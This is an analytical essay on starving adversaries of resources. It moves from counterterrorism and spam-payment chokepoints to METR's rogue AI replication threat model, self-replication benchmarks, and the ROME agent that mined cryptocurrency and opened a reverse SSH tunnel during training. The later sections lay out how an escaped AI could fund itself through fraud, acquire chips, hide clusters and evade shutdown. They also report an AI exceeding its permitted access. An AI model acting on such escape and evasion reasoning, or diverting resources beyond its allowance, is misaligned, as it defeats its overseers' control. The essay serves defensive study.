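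Yasutaka Tominaga found that a strike on one group's leader can also deter groups that the government did not target, but does not reduce violence overall (summarized in PoliSciData's *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*).

### Going after the money

A financier looks like a better target than a bomb builder, because one source of money may support builders in several towns. The US government planned this way from the start. President George W. Bush's 2001 directive on terrorism told agencies to go after finances as well as organizations. In the roundtable introduced by Tankel, Whiteside notes that freezing assets was one of four lines of work in the Defense Secretary's guidance. Whiteside takes the later growth of these measures as a sign that manhunts were never the whole strategy.

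The effect of financial policing is harder to establish. Jordan, Price and Johnston did not estimate it separately, and it could distort Price's results. If a government froze a group's accounts in the same years that it captured the leader, Price's estimate of the capture's effect might include some of the damage from the lost money. Price found that groups fighting richer states tended to end sooner. Financial policing may be one reason, but rich states also have more informants and better-equipped police.

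The total value of frozen accounts would not show how much the freezes hurt terrorist groups, a weakness it shares with JIEDDO's output measures. The harm from losing a million dollars depends on whether a group can raise another million. Jordan thinks many groups can, and argues in her reply to Price that they develop routines for raising money and contributions that don't depend on one charismatic person. Price found that groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them, and he suggests that allies can pool resources. Freezing a group's account may therefore only push it to borrow from an ally.

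Cutting off money probably works better against organizations that pay salaries and run offices than against a small cell of volunteers with homemade explosives, which has little need for banks.

### People and materials that a network can replace

Every roadside bomb needs explosives, and for a time fertilizer seemed to be the ingredient that defenders could control. Bomb makers in Afghanistan used fertilizer smuggled from Pakistan. According to GAO testimony republished by DefenceTalk, JIEDDO invited fertilizer producers to a conference on homemade explosives in late 2011 and advised them on marking their product to make it harder to smuggle. Working with producers was attractive because there are fewer of them than there are roads. But farmers also need fertilizer, so officials had to distinguish a small illegal trade from a large legal one. A marked bag that gets past the border still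 works in a bomb, and bomb makers can also use other explosives.

The distinction between a role and whatever fills it also applies to people. Price argues that removing a leader should work when the leader is both important to the group and hard to replace. He thinks this is usually true of terrorist groups because they are secretive and depend on loyalty to an individual. Drug cartels, which can attract a replacement with money, have mostly survived the loss of their leaders.

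In some groups, one person did seem indispensable. Johnston describes the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement in Sri Lanka that relied on its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, for strategy and operations. The authorities captured him during each of its two uprisings, and both times his subordinates failed to carry out his plans and the movement quickly lost. The capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 also crippled the Shining Path in Peru.

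Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, was an obvious candidate for an irreplaceable specialist. Jordan recounts that Hamas responded directly to his assassination with four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people, so someone else evidently knew how to build the bombs. Losing skilled people may still lower the quality of attacks. Johnston cites political scientist Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's targeted killings made Hamas's attacks less deadly but more frequent.

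Al-Qaeda in Iraq went further and prepared for the loss of its leaders. A US strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006. Whiteside argues that his death helped the group, because the group replaced a controversial foreigner with a low-profile Iraqi bureaucrat and then standardized how it would choose the next leader. It attached legitimacy to the position, not the person. When its successor organization, the Islamic State, lost Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, it named a new caliph without revealing his real identity, and none of its foreign provinces broke away. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* applied a similar theory of organizational resilience to al-Qaeda and predicted that Osama bin Laden's death was unlikely to cause it significant decline.

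Groups can also split into small cells that know little about each other, so that a captured member has few people to betray. Jordan's case studies suggest that already decentralized groups withstand the loss of a leader better. Johnston replies that there is little evidence for this in general, and that cells which can't safely meet or communicate will struggle to organize large, sophisticated attacks. Both could be right about different kinds of violence. Planting a roadside bomb takes only a few people and some local knowledge, so cells can keep doing it after they can no longer organize larger attacks.

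### How the network line meets the four conditions

Of the four conditions for a useful chokepoint, bomb networks come closest to meeting the first, necessity. A roadside bomb requires money, materials, a builder and somebody to plant it. Bomb networks do much worse on substitutes, because attackers needed a builder and a source of explosives, but not the particular ones that soldiers removed. The Sri Lankan case shows that a person can occasionally be the chokepoint, but a defender may not know this until after the arrest.

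Finding members of these networks depended heavily on people outside the military. The subcommittee that reviewed JIEDDO in 2008 listed more tips from locals among the possible reasons for lower casualties in Iraq, and Johnston notes that members of a leader's own group sometimes supply the information that governments use to find him. Surveillance and databases helped governments use such information to locate people. Where residents feared or supported the insurgents, more agencies and better cameras could only partly make up for the lack of tips. This reliance on residents also makes it harder to separate the effects of attacking the network from those of politics, since the Anbar Awakening may have helped soldiers find bomb makers while also reducing the number of people willing to work for them.

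An insurgency can't win with one roadside bomb and has to keep planting them for years, so defenders could still prevent next month's bomb with a raid that came too late to stop this week's. But delay also gives a group time to train deputies and write rules for succession, which may be why Price found that losing a leader has less effect on older groups. Young groups can survive the loss too. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was only a few years old when Zarqawi died, and in 2014 its successor declared a caliphate.

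## The banks behind spam

Soldiers hunting bomb networks usually learned whether a group could replace someone only after removing him. Computer scientists studying email spam had an easier time because they could buy from the sellers and see which companies handled each sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam advertisements from the link in the email to the parcel in the mail to find the stage where sellers had the fewest alternatives.

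Most anti-spam companies concentrated on filtering email, which was only the first stage of the spam business. Spammers sent the advertisements, often through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and typically earned a commission of 30% to 50% from an "affiliate program". The program ran the online store, took the payments and arranged delivery.

One sale could involve half a dozen countries. On October 27, 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. It linked to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A machine in China directed browsers to the store, which ran on a machine in Brazil, and the checkout page came from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later a packet of tablets arrived from Chennai, India. In principle, a defender could stop such a sale at any of these stages.

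### Following a billion links

From August through October 2010, the researchers collected about 969 million links from spam. Some came from anti-spam companies and others from botnet software that the team ran itself. Most were duplicates. The team's software tried to open nearly 15 million of them, enough to cover the domains (names such as example.com) behind 98% of the total. The researchers focused on links to stores selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. By grouping stores with nearly identical pages, they connected 365 million links to 45 affiliate programs.

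The researchers couldn't tell from the links who took the money, so they attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. They used a new card each time and an internet connection near the delivery address so that the order would pass the seller's fraud checks. To stay within the law, they bought only items such as herbal products and software they already had a license for. Of these orders, 76 were authorized and 56 went through to final payment. The card issuer gave the team its transaction records, which included a code for the seller's bank.

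The researchers found only 13 such banks, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That percentage is weighted by the amount of spam, so a program that sent huge amounts of email but sold little would still count heavily. It also depends on the assumption that every store in a program used the same bank as the stores the team bought from, which seems reasonable because the team found only two exceptions.

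### What a replacement costs

Domain registration and web hosting were also concentrated, so concentration alone would not have singled out the banks. One Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, and 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. Levchenko and colleagues therefore also considered what a seller would lose if a defender took a resource away, counting both the cost of an equivalent replacement and the revenue missed while looking for one.

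The table combines their figures with some from McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers.

| What the seller needs | Alternatives | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 in bulk; minutes |
| Server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month for a host that resists complaints; available on demand |
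| Supplier of goods | 13 in a small sample, probably many more | Not measured |
| Merchant bank account | A small number of banks willing to take risky sellers | Setup fees and possible loss of money the bank is holding; days or weeks |

Banks hold back some of a seller's revenue because customers can dispute a card payment months later, and the bank has to cover the refund if the seller has disappeared. According to McCoy and colleagues, banks and payment companies that serve risky sellers commonly keep 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. Suppose a program sells $500,000 of pills a month and its bank keeps 10% for 180 days. The bank then has about $300,000 of the program's money at any time. If the bank closes the account and keeps that money, and the program needs three weeks to find another bank, the program loses the $300,000 and about $350,000 in sales, whereas it could replace a lost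 domain in a few minutes for a dollar.

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the main study to see where the sellers went. Many stayed with the same bank. Others moved, but almost always to a bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. This is better evidence that banks were scarce than the original count, because it covers what sellers did when they needed another bank.

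The team doubted that pressure on the foreign banks would work quickly enough, and the sales may have been legal in those banks' countries. The team suggested instead that American banks refuse certain kinds of online card payment to the banks on the list. Investigators could update the list with a few undercover purchases faster than a seller could open a new account. The researchers called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The policy could also block honest merchants who used the same banks, and it would rely on sellers labeling their business correctly.

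### When brand owners had accounts closed

The pressure on the banks came from card networks and brand owners. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised its fines. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit from a store and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the store's bank and tell it to act or face a penalty. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on roughly 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programs. They compared this with their own purchases from 40 programs, in which 429 of 676 attempts succeeded.

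In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program:

| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | about 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
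| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks, but over the whole sample they hardly changed how often sales stopped. Among software sellers, sales stopped after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints (38%), and among drug sellers after 4 of 32 (13%), compared with 18% of accounts without complaints. These numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because the seller recognized an undercover buyer. A forced move was still expensive, because a program probably forfeited the money its old bank was holding, often more than $1 million.

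The software campaign went better because one large manufacturer pursued every program and every new account the programs opened. In late November 2011, the program OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had "stopped working" and that it was closing while it looked for another. Around then, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that the trade was ending, and a week later that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues knew of two that stayed open. Both had removed the complaining manufacturer's products from their stores and kept selling other companies' software. Their banks let them continue because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

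Drug sellers had more money and more ways to stay in business. PharmCash, a medium-sized program, had bank accounts in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. It lost both within two months, opened new ones at the same banks, lost those after another round of complaints, and moved to two Chinese banks. Other drug sellers began to disguise their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false label rose from about 10% when the research began in 2010 to close to 70% in its last two months. This made the sellers' accounts easier to close, because mislabeling broke the card networks' rules and a bank could act on it without a complaint from a brand owner.

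Sellers also tried to keep investigators out. Some telephoned new customers, and others asked for identity documents or a prescription. After one program began requiring photo ID, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. A few programs sold only to existing customers, although repeat orders might make up just 30% of sales.

A seller that lost an account could expect weeks of disruption while it looked for another. The purchases ended in mid-2012, so how long the software sellers stayed closed is less certain. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" only raises a seller's costs, and that driving it out of business takes persistence. The approach also seems to have worked beyond counterfeits. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, a dissertation on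 online crime, that cutting off payments could limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

### Ransoms in cryptocurrency

Some software sellers who lost card payments switched to Bitcoin or PayPal, and by all accounts they failed. A customer who didn't want to learn how to use Bitcoin could buy from another store. Victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, can't go to another store. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, traces ransomware to programs that frightened individuals into paying. Attackers now typically demand cryptocurrency, and many also copy the victim's data and threaten to publish it. This counts as adaptation even if the people behind ransomware never sold pills, because online crime as a whole now has a large business that doesn't need card payments.

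An extortion gang can rely on cryptocurrency partly because it needs so few paying victims. In 2021 a gang called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organizations through a flaw in one file-transfer product. Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to a quarter of them paid, and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. That is only a few dozen payments. A gang can help each victim buy cryptocurrency, which a pharmacy could hardly do for every order. Cryptocurrency payments are also final, so no bank needs to hold back part of the gang's income in case of refunds.

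Ransomware income has stopped growing, but headlines about its decline are probably premature. The research company Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. This is 8% below the current 2024 figure of $892 million. But the 2024 figure was $813 million at first and rose as researchers identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million in the same way.

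The change in victims' behavior is much larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025 (The Record gives 28%), and that Chainalysis credits better responses to attacks and closer attention from regulators. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that victims resolved nearly 80% of the firm's cases from the third quarter of 2026 without paying, although the median payment among those who paid was $400,000. A victim who can restore its files is buying only a promise to delete stolen data, and leaked chats from one gang identified several victims who had paid for secrecy. So the pressure on ransomware income seems to come mainly from victims who refuse to pay, while those who want to pay still can. Google Cloud expects that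 lower profits may lead some attackers to find other ways to make money.

Police have done the most damage by going after a gang's operations. *Inside LockBit*, a 2025 study of the LockBit ransomware gang, cites an estimate that the gang's revenue fell by almost 80% after agencies from 12 countries acted against it, but LockBit relaunched and stayed active through 2024. Seizures of ransom money are small by comparison. In *Justice Department Announces Seizure of Over $2.8 Million in Cryptocurrency*, the US Department of Justice describes taking that sum from one alleged attacker and says its computer crime section has obtained orders returning more than $350 million to victims since 2020. Although that total includes other cybercrimes, it is less than half of what ransomware victims paid in 2025 alone.

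Governments can recover more stolen money when the victim reports the theft immediately and a company has the power to freeze the funds. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The Justice Department's *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* puts the amount frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion. Investigators froze some of the money within minutes. About $1.1 billion was in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and its issuer, Circle, helped them. Investigators could not get the same help with Bitcoin, which has no issuer. More than half the money was still lost, despite the unusually fast response.

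Money launderers are also harder to cut off than the spam sellers' banks. Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800 in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). One group can run many wallets, so there may be fewer independent launderers than wallets. A new wallet costs almost nothing, so blocking one may achieve little more than taking down a spammer's domain does.

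### Selling to the public

The spam sellers depended on banks because they needed many small payments from strangers, who had credit cards and were unlikely to bother with other ways to pay. McCoy and colleagues cite one large online pharmacy that received over 95% of its revenue through card networks and similar systems. Only Visa and MasterCard reached most Western customers, and both could fine the banks that served the sellers.

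Because sellers dealt with strangers, investigators could buy from them too and identify a seller's bank account for a few tens of dollars. This met one of the four conditions for a useful chokepoint, visibility, which is usually hard to achieve. Sellers also relied on ongoing sales, so closing an account 30 days after a complaint still damaged the business.

A rogue AI that supported itself by selling to the public would have the same weakness if banks could tell its sales from ordinary automated business, but one that supported itself by theft would not.

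## Could an escaped AI earn money and find hardware? METR's 2024 analysis

An AI that supported itself by stealing wouldn't need a merchant account, but it would still have to buy chips with the stolen money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined how an AI might do this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). The paper was the fullest early attempt to work out whether authorities could deprive an escaped AI of money and hardware, and it concerned systems more capable than any that existed at the time.

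METR, then also known as ARC Evals, had proposed the underlying idea in July 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI's capacity to gain resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that the original framework did not require the AI to break out by itself. Someone could steal the weights, or a developer could publish them.

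### Income from fraud

METR's 2024 analysis describes a scenario that begins when a model's weights spread beyond its developer's control. Agents running on those weights earn money, buy chips, and use them to run more copies, which can earn more money. The agents also evade authorities who try to shut them down. A defender who is too late to keep the weights secret could still try to break this loop by cutting off the agents' money or chips, or by finding where they hide.

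METR used business email fraud as an example of how rogue AI agents could earn money. In this kind of fraud, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. METR supposed that rogue agents captured 5% of the proceeds. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from such fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, so a 5% share would be about $145 million a year. Earning that much may not take many victims. In 2015, one such fraud cost Ubiquiti more than $46 million, and three of that size would bring in almost as much as the 5% share.

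The 5% is an assumption, and it could be too high. Criminals keep less than their victims lose, because launderers take a share and banks recover some payments. Rogue agents would also compete with human criminals who use the same AI tools.

The evidence that AI can write the emails is stronger. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found, in an experiment on human subjects, that about 54% of recipients clicked a link in targeted emails written by AI. Emails by human experts did equally well, compared with about 12% for control emails. People who click a link won't necessarily send money, though, and the researchers warned that large profits might last only until people and companies adapted.

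### How many chips the money would rent

METR's authors disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach a scale of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is a datacenter AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Researchers often use it as a unit of computing power, so 10,000 H100-equivalents can be other chips that together do as much computing as 10,000 H100s.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 such chips, but running it takes only a few. Agents with 10,000 H100s might therefore be able to train their own model, and agents with far fewer could still run the one they had.

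*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, $145 million would rent between 4,100 and 6,600 H100s around the clock for a year, if the agents spent it on nothing else. Renting 10,000 would cost between $219 million and $350 million, or roughly 8% to 12% of the 2023 fraud losses. METR's 5% is therefore not far below what the disputed scale would require.

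The same prices give a rough idea of how much each installation of a model would have to earn. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights have to fit in it.

| Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes (an open model that Air and colleagues tested) | 2 | $44,000–$70,000 |
| 1 terabyte (about the size of the top open models, according to Barnett) | 13 | $285,000–$456,000 |
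| 5 terabytes (a hypothetical larger model) | 63 | $1.4–2.2 million |

These are minimums, since a running model also needs memory for the tasks it is processing. But one installation can work on many tasks at once, so thirteen chips could support a sizable group of agents.

Whether the agents multiply depends on their profit margin. Suppose each rented chip brings in r dollars a month and costs c dollars to rent, the agents spend all their income on next month's rent, and defenders shut down a share d of the chips each month. The number of chips then changes every month by a factor of

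(r / c) × (1 − d)

If a chip that costs $2,500 a month earned a hypothetical $3,000 a month, the population of AI agents would grow by 20% a month without interference. Defenders could stop that growth by shutting down a sixth of the population each month, or through customer checks that push the agents toward suppliers who charge $3,000. Defenses can therefore be imperfect and still stop the population from growing when the margin is thin, and the margin would probably shrink as more agents tried to defraud the same companies.

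The calculation applies to rented chips. An agent that owns its chips mainly pays for electricity and space, so losing income would stop it from expanding but might not stop the copies it already runs.

### Chips in known hands

METR thought agents could buy chips at retail or through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Either way, they would probably need people to accept deliveries and plug in machines. Those people could talk to the police, as residents and group members did about bomb-makers.

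The main reason to doubt that agents could get many chips this way is that most chips are in known places. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large datacenters, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If governments and cloud companies guarded new production more carefully each year, a rogue AI would increasingly have to rely on old hardware. A later section covers rules that might achieve this.

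This argument concerns the share of the world's chips that an escaped AI could get, and it may not need a large one. Keeping it below 5% would stop it from competing with AI companies but would not get rid of it. Barnett points out that the number of chips outside the big datacenters will grow even if their share stays small, and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

Gains in training efficiency also make the defender's job harder. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, 1,000 hidden chips could, two years from now, train a model that would require 9,000 today.

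Guarding chips also depends on suppliers wanting to report suspicious customers. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional offshoot of the AI 2027 scenario, describes a cloud company that notices several accounts buying large amounts of compute with cryptocurrency and realizes that an AI controls them. If the company reported this, the authorities would probably confiscate the AI without compensation. So the company, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. The story isn't evidence that a real company would do this, but a supplier does lose revenue when it reports a paying customer.

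### Hidden cells and slow growth

METR expected that agents could spread their chips over many hidden clusters, and that it would be impractical for the authorities to find the clusters. This is the most important claim in its analysis, because a defender who can find them doesn't need to cut off the agents' money.

How long the clusters last depends on what they have in common. Suppose there are a hundred, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding each one in a given month. If a discovery reveals nothing about the others, about 54 are still running after a year, and the survivors can replace the losses by growing just over 5% a month. If all hundred use the same money launderer, and finding one leads investigators to the rest, investigators have a 99% chance of exposing the whole network in the first month.

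Copies of one AI might find it harder than insurgents do to work in separate cells, because they have the same weights and may make the same mistakes. Air and colleagues did find that copies in their experiments moved files and set up new machines in different ways, which would make them harder to detect with one fixed pattern. But different methods can still share a weakness, and nobody was trying to trace these copies.

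But separation would also make it hard for hidden clusters to work together on large projects, much as insurgent cells struggle when they can't communicate safely. Training a better model, for example, currently takes thousands of chips working closely together. Barnett warns that advances in distributed training, which splits the work between distant sites, could reduce this difficulty.

An AI that has to hide would probably grow slowly, because every purchase and every fraud could expose it. It would have to turn down opportunities that a legitimate company would take. Meanwhile, AI companies would be improving their models with far more chips, and could use those models to search for the escaped AI. These are good reasons to doubt that an escaped AI of roughly human ability would overtake everyone else.

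METR's analysis is less reassuring if governments slow down AI development because of the danger. Companies have employees and offices, so they would mostly have to comply, but the hidden agents would carry on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that pressure on the agents could also improve them, because copies that earn more and hide better would outlast the others. This would require copies to differ in lasting ways, for example because some retrain or modify themselves.

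Authorities could probably keep such a population small but would have trouble eliminating it. Barnett thinks shutting down a catastrophically dangerous model of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult, even with worldwide emergency measures. He also notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. Limiting the numbers of those systems might be enough.

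### Tests of self-replication since 2024

The skills that METR described have improved quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results from RepliBench, the institute's tests of the separate skills that self-replication requires. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

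The tasks include passing a know-your-customer check and buying compute from a cloud company. Models did best at simplified versions of these early steps, getting money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. This is discouraging for defenders who want to stop a rogue AI at the bank or the cloud company, although the institute used simulated services where possible, and a simulated bank presumably has no fraud team that might freeze the account later.

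The UK AI Security Institute treats the tests mainly as a way to rule out danger. A model probably can't replicate on its own unless it can do all the tasks, and even then it might fail to put them together. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research published a test that combined several steps. They told agents to break into a computer and install a working copy of a model on it. Pan and colleagues had earlier reported a 70% success rate for a model copying itself, but they gave it access to the second machine from the start. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

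| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an open model | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Anthropic's Claude models could already break into this target in 2025, so they improved almost entirely by getting better at the installation, which the UK institute had found to be one of the hardest steps for models the year before.

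Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so in this test they copied an open Qwen model. The 81% therefore does not show that Claude can escape. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, a Qwen agent spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But longer chains were unreliable. In repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, the second step succeeded in 9% of the runs without a refusal and the third in 6%. At 9%, an agent would need about eleven attempts on average for each new copy.

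The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of a company's usual defenses, and the researchers gave the agents the address. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried less about an AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. One security expert, O'Reilly, noted that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that "no one has done this in the wild, as far as I know" with a language model.

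A model that can replicate itself will not necessarily try to. The agents in Palisade's test were following instructions, and the UK institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, though its report predates the OpenAI incidents of 2026. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have given self-replication a smaller role in their safety policies, even as models have got better at it.

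The agents in the Palisade test broke into their hardware instead of paying for it. This is the test's most important feature for the question of starving an AI of resources, because METR's calculations about fraud would matter much less if a rogue AI didn't have to pay for hardware. The AI would still have to find machines with powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, because few publicly reachable servers have such chips.

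The number may be growing. Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* describes a census that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running AI models in 130 countries. Many of these could be too small to run a capable agent or too well protected to break into, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on how many an escaped AI could take over.

The agent could set up copies much faster than companies usually detect intrusions. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. An AI might be detected sooner, since it has to move more than a hundred gigabytes and then keep expensive chips busy, which the chips' owner has reason to notice.

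## ROME: an agent caught mining cryptocurrency

A company can sometimes catch an AI misusing its chips even when nobody there is looking for that. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ROME, an agent developed by teams linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. During training, the agent used the teams' graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer.

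ROME has about 30 billion parameters (learned weights) and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. It is much smaller than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen model the team compared it with. The team trained ROME to do software work that takes many steps, such as running commands and fixing errors until a program works.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful attempts. An attempt earned a reward only if its result passed all of the task's tests, a rule that does not discourage an agent from also running extra programs. The team relied on sandboxes, closed-off environments that should have kept the agent's commands from reaching other systems.

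Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency's network in return for new coins. It takes a lot of computing, so criminals who break into servers often install mining software that runs at the owner's expense.

### From the firewall to the agent's logs

The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach resources on the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers met urgently and treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, suspecting a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder.

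But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the researchers found that the agent itself had started the commands that led to the traffic. No task included instructions to mine cryptocurrency or open an outside connection, and the agent didn't need to do either to complete its tasks.

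The timing of the alerts is weaker evidence the more often the agent was running code. Ten alerts would all occur while the agent was running code by chance about once in a thousand cases if it ran code half the time, but in 60% of cases if it ran code 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of alerts nor how often the agent ran code. The logs are better evidence because they connect particular commands to particular traffic.

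In the instance the team found most striking, the agent opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control one computer from another. Firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers but restrict outgoing ones less. A reverse tunnel starts as an outgoing connection, and the computer at the far end can then send commands back through it. Whoever controlled the outside address might have been able to operate the Alibaba machine.

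The researchers also found that some of the graphics chips set aside for training were mining cryptocurrency instead, which raised their costs. They do not say whether anyone would have noticed this from the chips' workload without the firewall alerts.

The team responded mainly by changing how it trained the model. It collected examples of unsafe behavior and built a system that adds inducements to act unsafely to ordinary tasks. For example, the system subtly steers an agent that is editing code toward changing protected system files. The team then produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, to use in later training. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

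### Doubts about the story

Few people noticed the incident until March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the team first published the paper in December and revised it in January. Neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, immediately answered The Block's request for comment.

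The later accounts add almost no new evidence, and some add mistakes. SC Media dates the alerts to between March 3 and March 7, 2026, weeks after the team had revised its paper. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) gives the impression that alarms went off and someone quickly stopped ROME, but the team reported that the violations recurred over multiple runs. The OECD's public database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary that seems to draw on a news article, so it does not independently confirm anything.

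Wang and colleagues don't say when the incident happened, how long it lasted, how many chips the agent diverted or how much money the mining earned. They also don't say who owned the account that received any coins or the computer at the other end of the tunnel. Without an earnings figure, the case is hard to compare with METR's scenario, in which rogue agents have to earn more than their chips cost to rent. An agent that mines on its developer's chips pays no rent, so it could profit from mining that would lose money on rented machines.

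Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own. An employee might have used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, or an outsider might have planted instructions or software that the agent then ran. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the team built many of its tasks from public code. Criminals do use AI tools to spread mining software, and *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity watchdog, that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running such software. If an agent installed a package with a hidden miner, its logs would still show that the agent had started the command.

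The researchers say that the agent initiated the relevant steps "proactively", and they had logs that outsiders haven't seen. They had little reason to invent an embarrassing story and put it in the middle of a long technical paper, so it seems likely that the agent ran the commands. Their case would be much stronger if they published the commands and the mining account, because outsiders could then check the account against known malware. A match would point to an outside attacker.

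It isn't even certain which model mined the cryptocurrency. The team writes that the behavior arose during reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME. But the team describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and says the safety examples were for later stages, including reinforcement learning. Larger models, including Claude and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, had generated some of the training data by working through tasks in sandboxes. The agent could have been one of those models or an early version of ROME.

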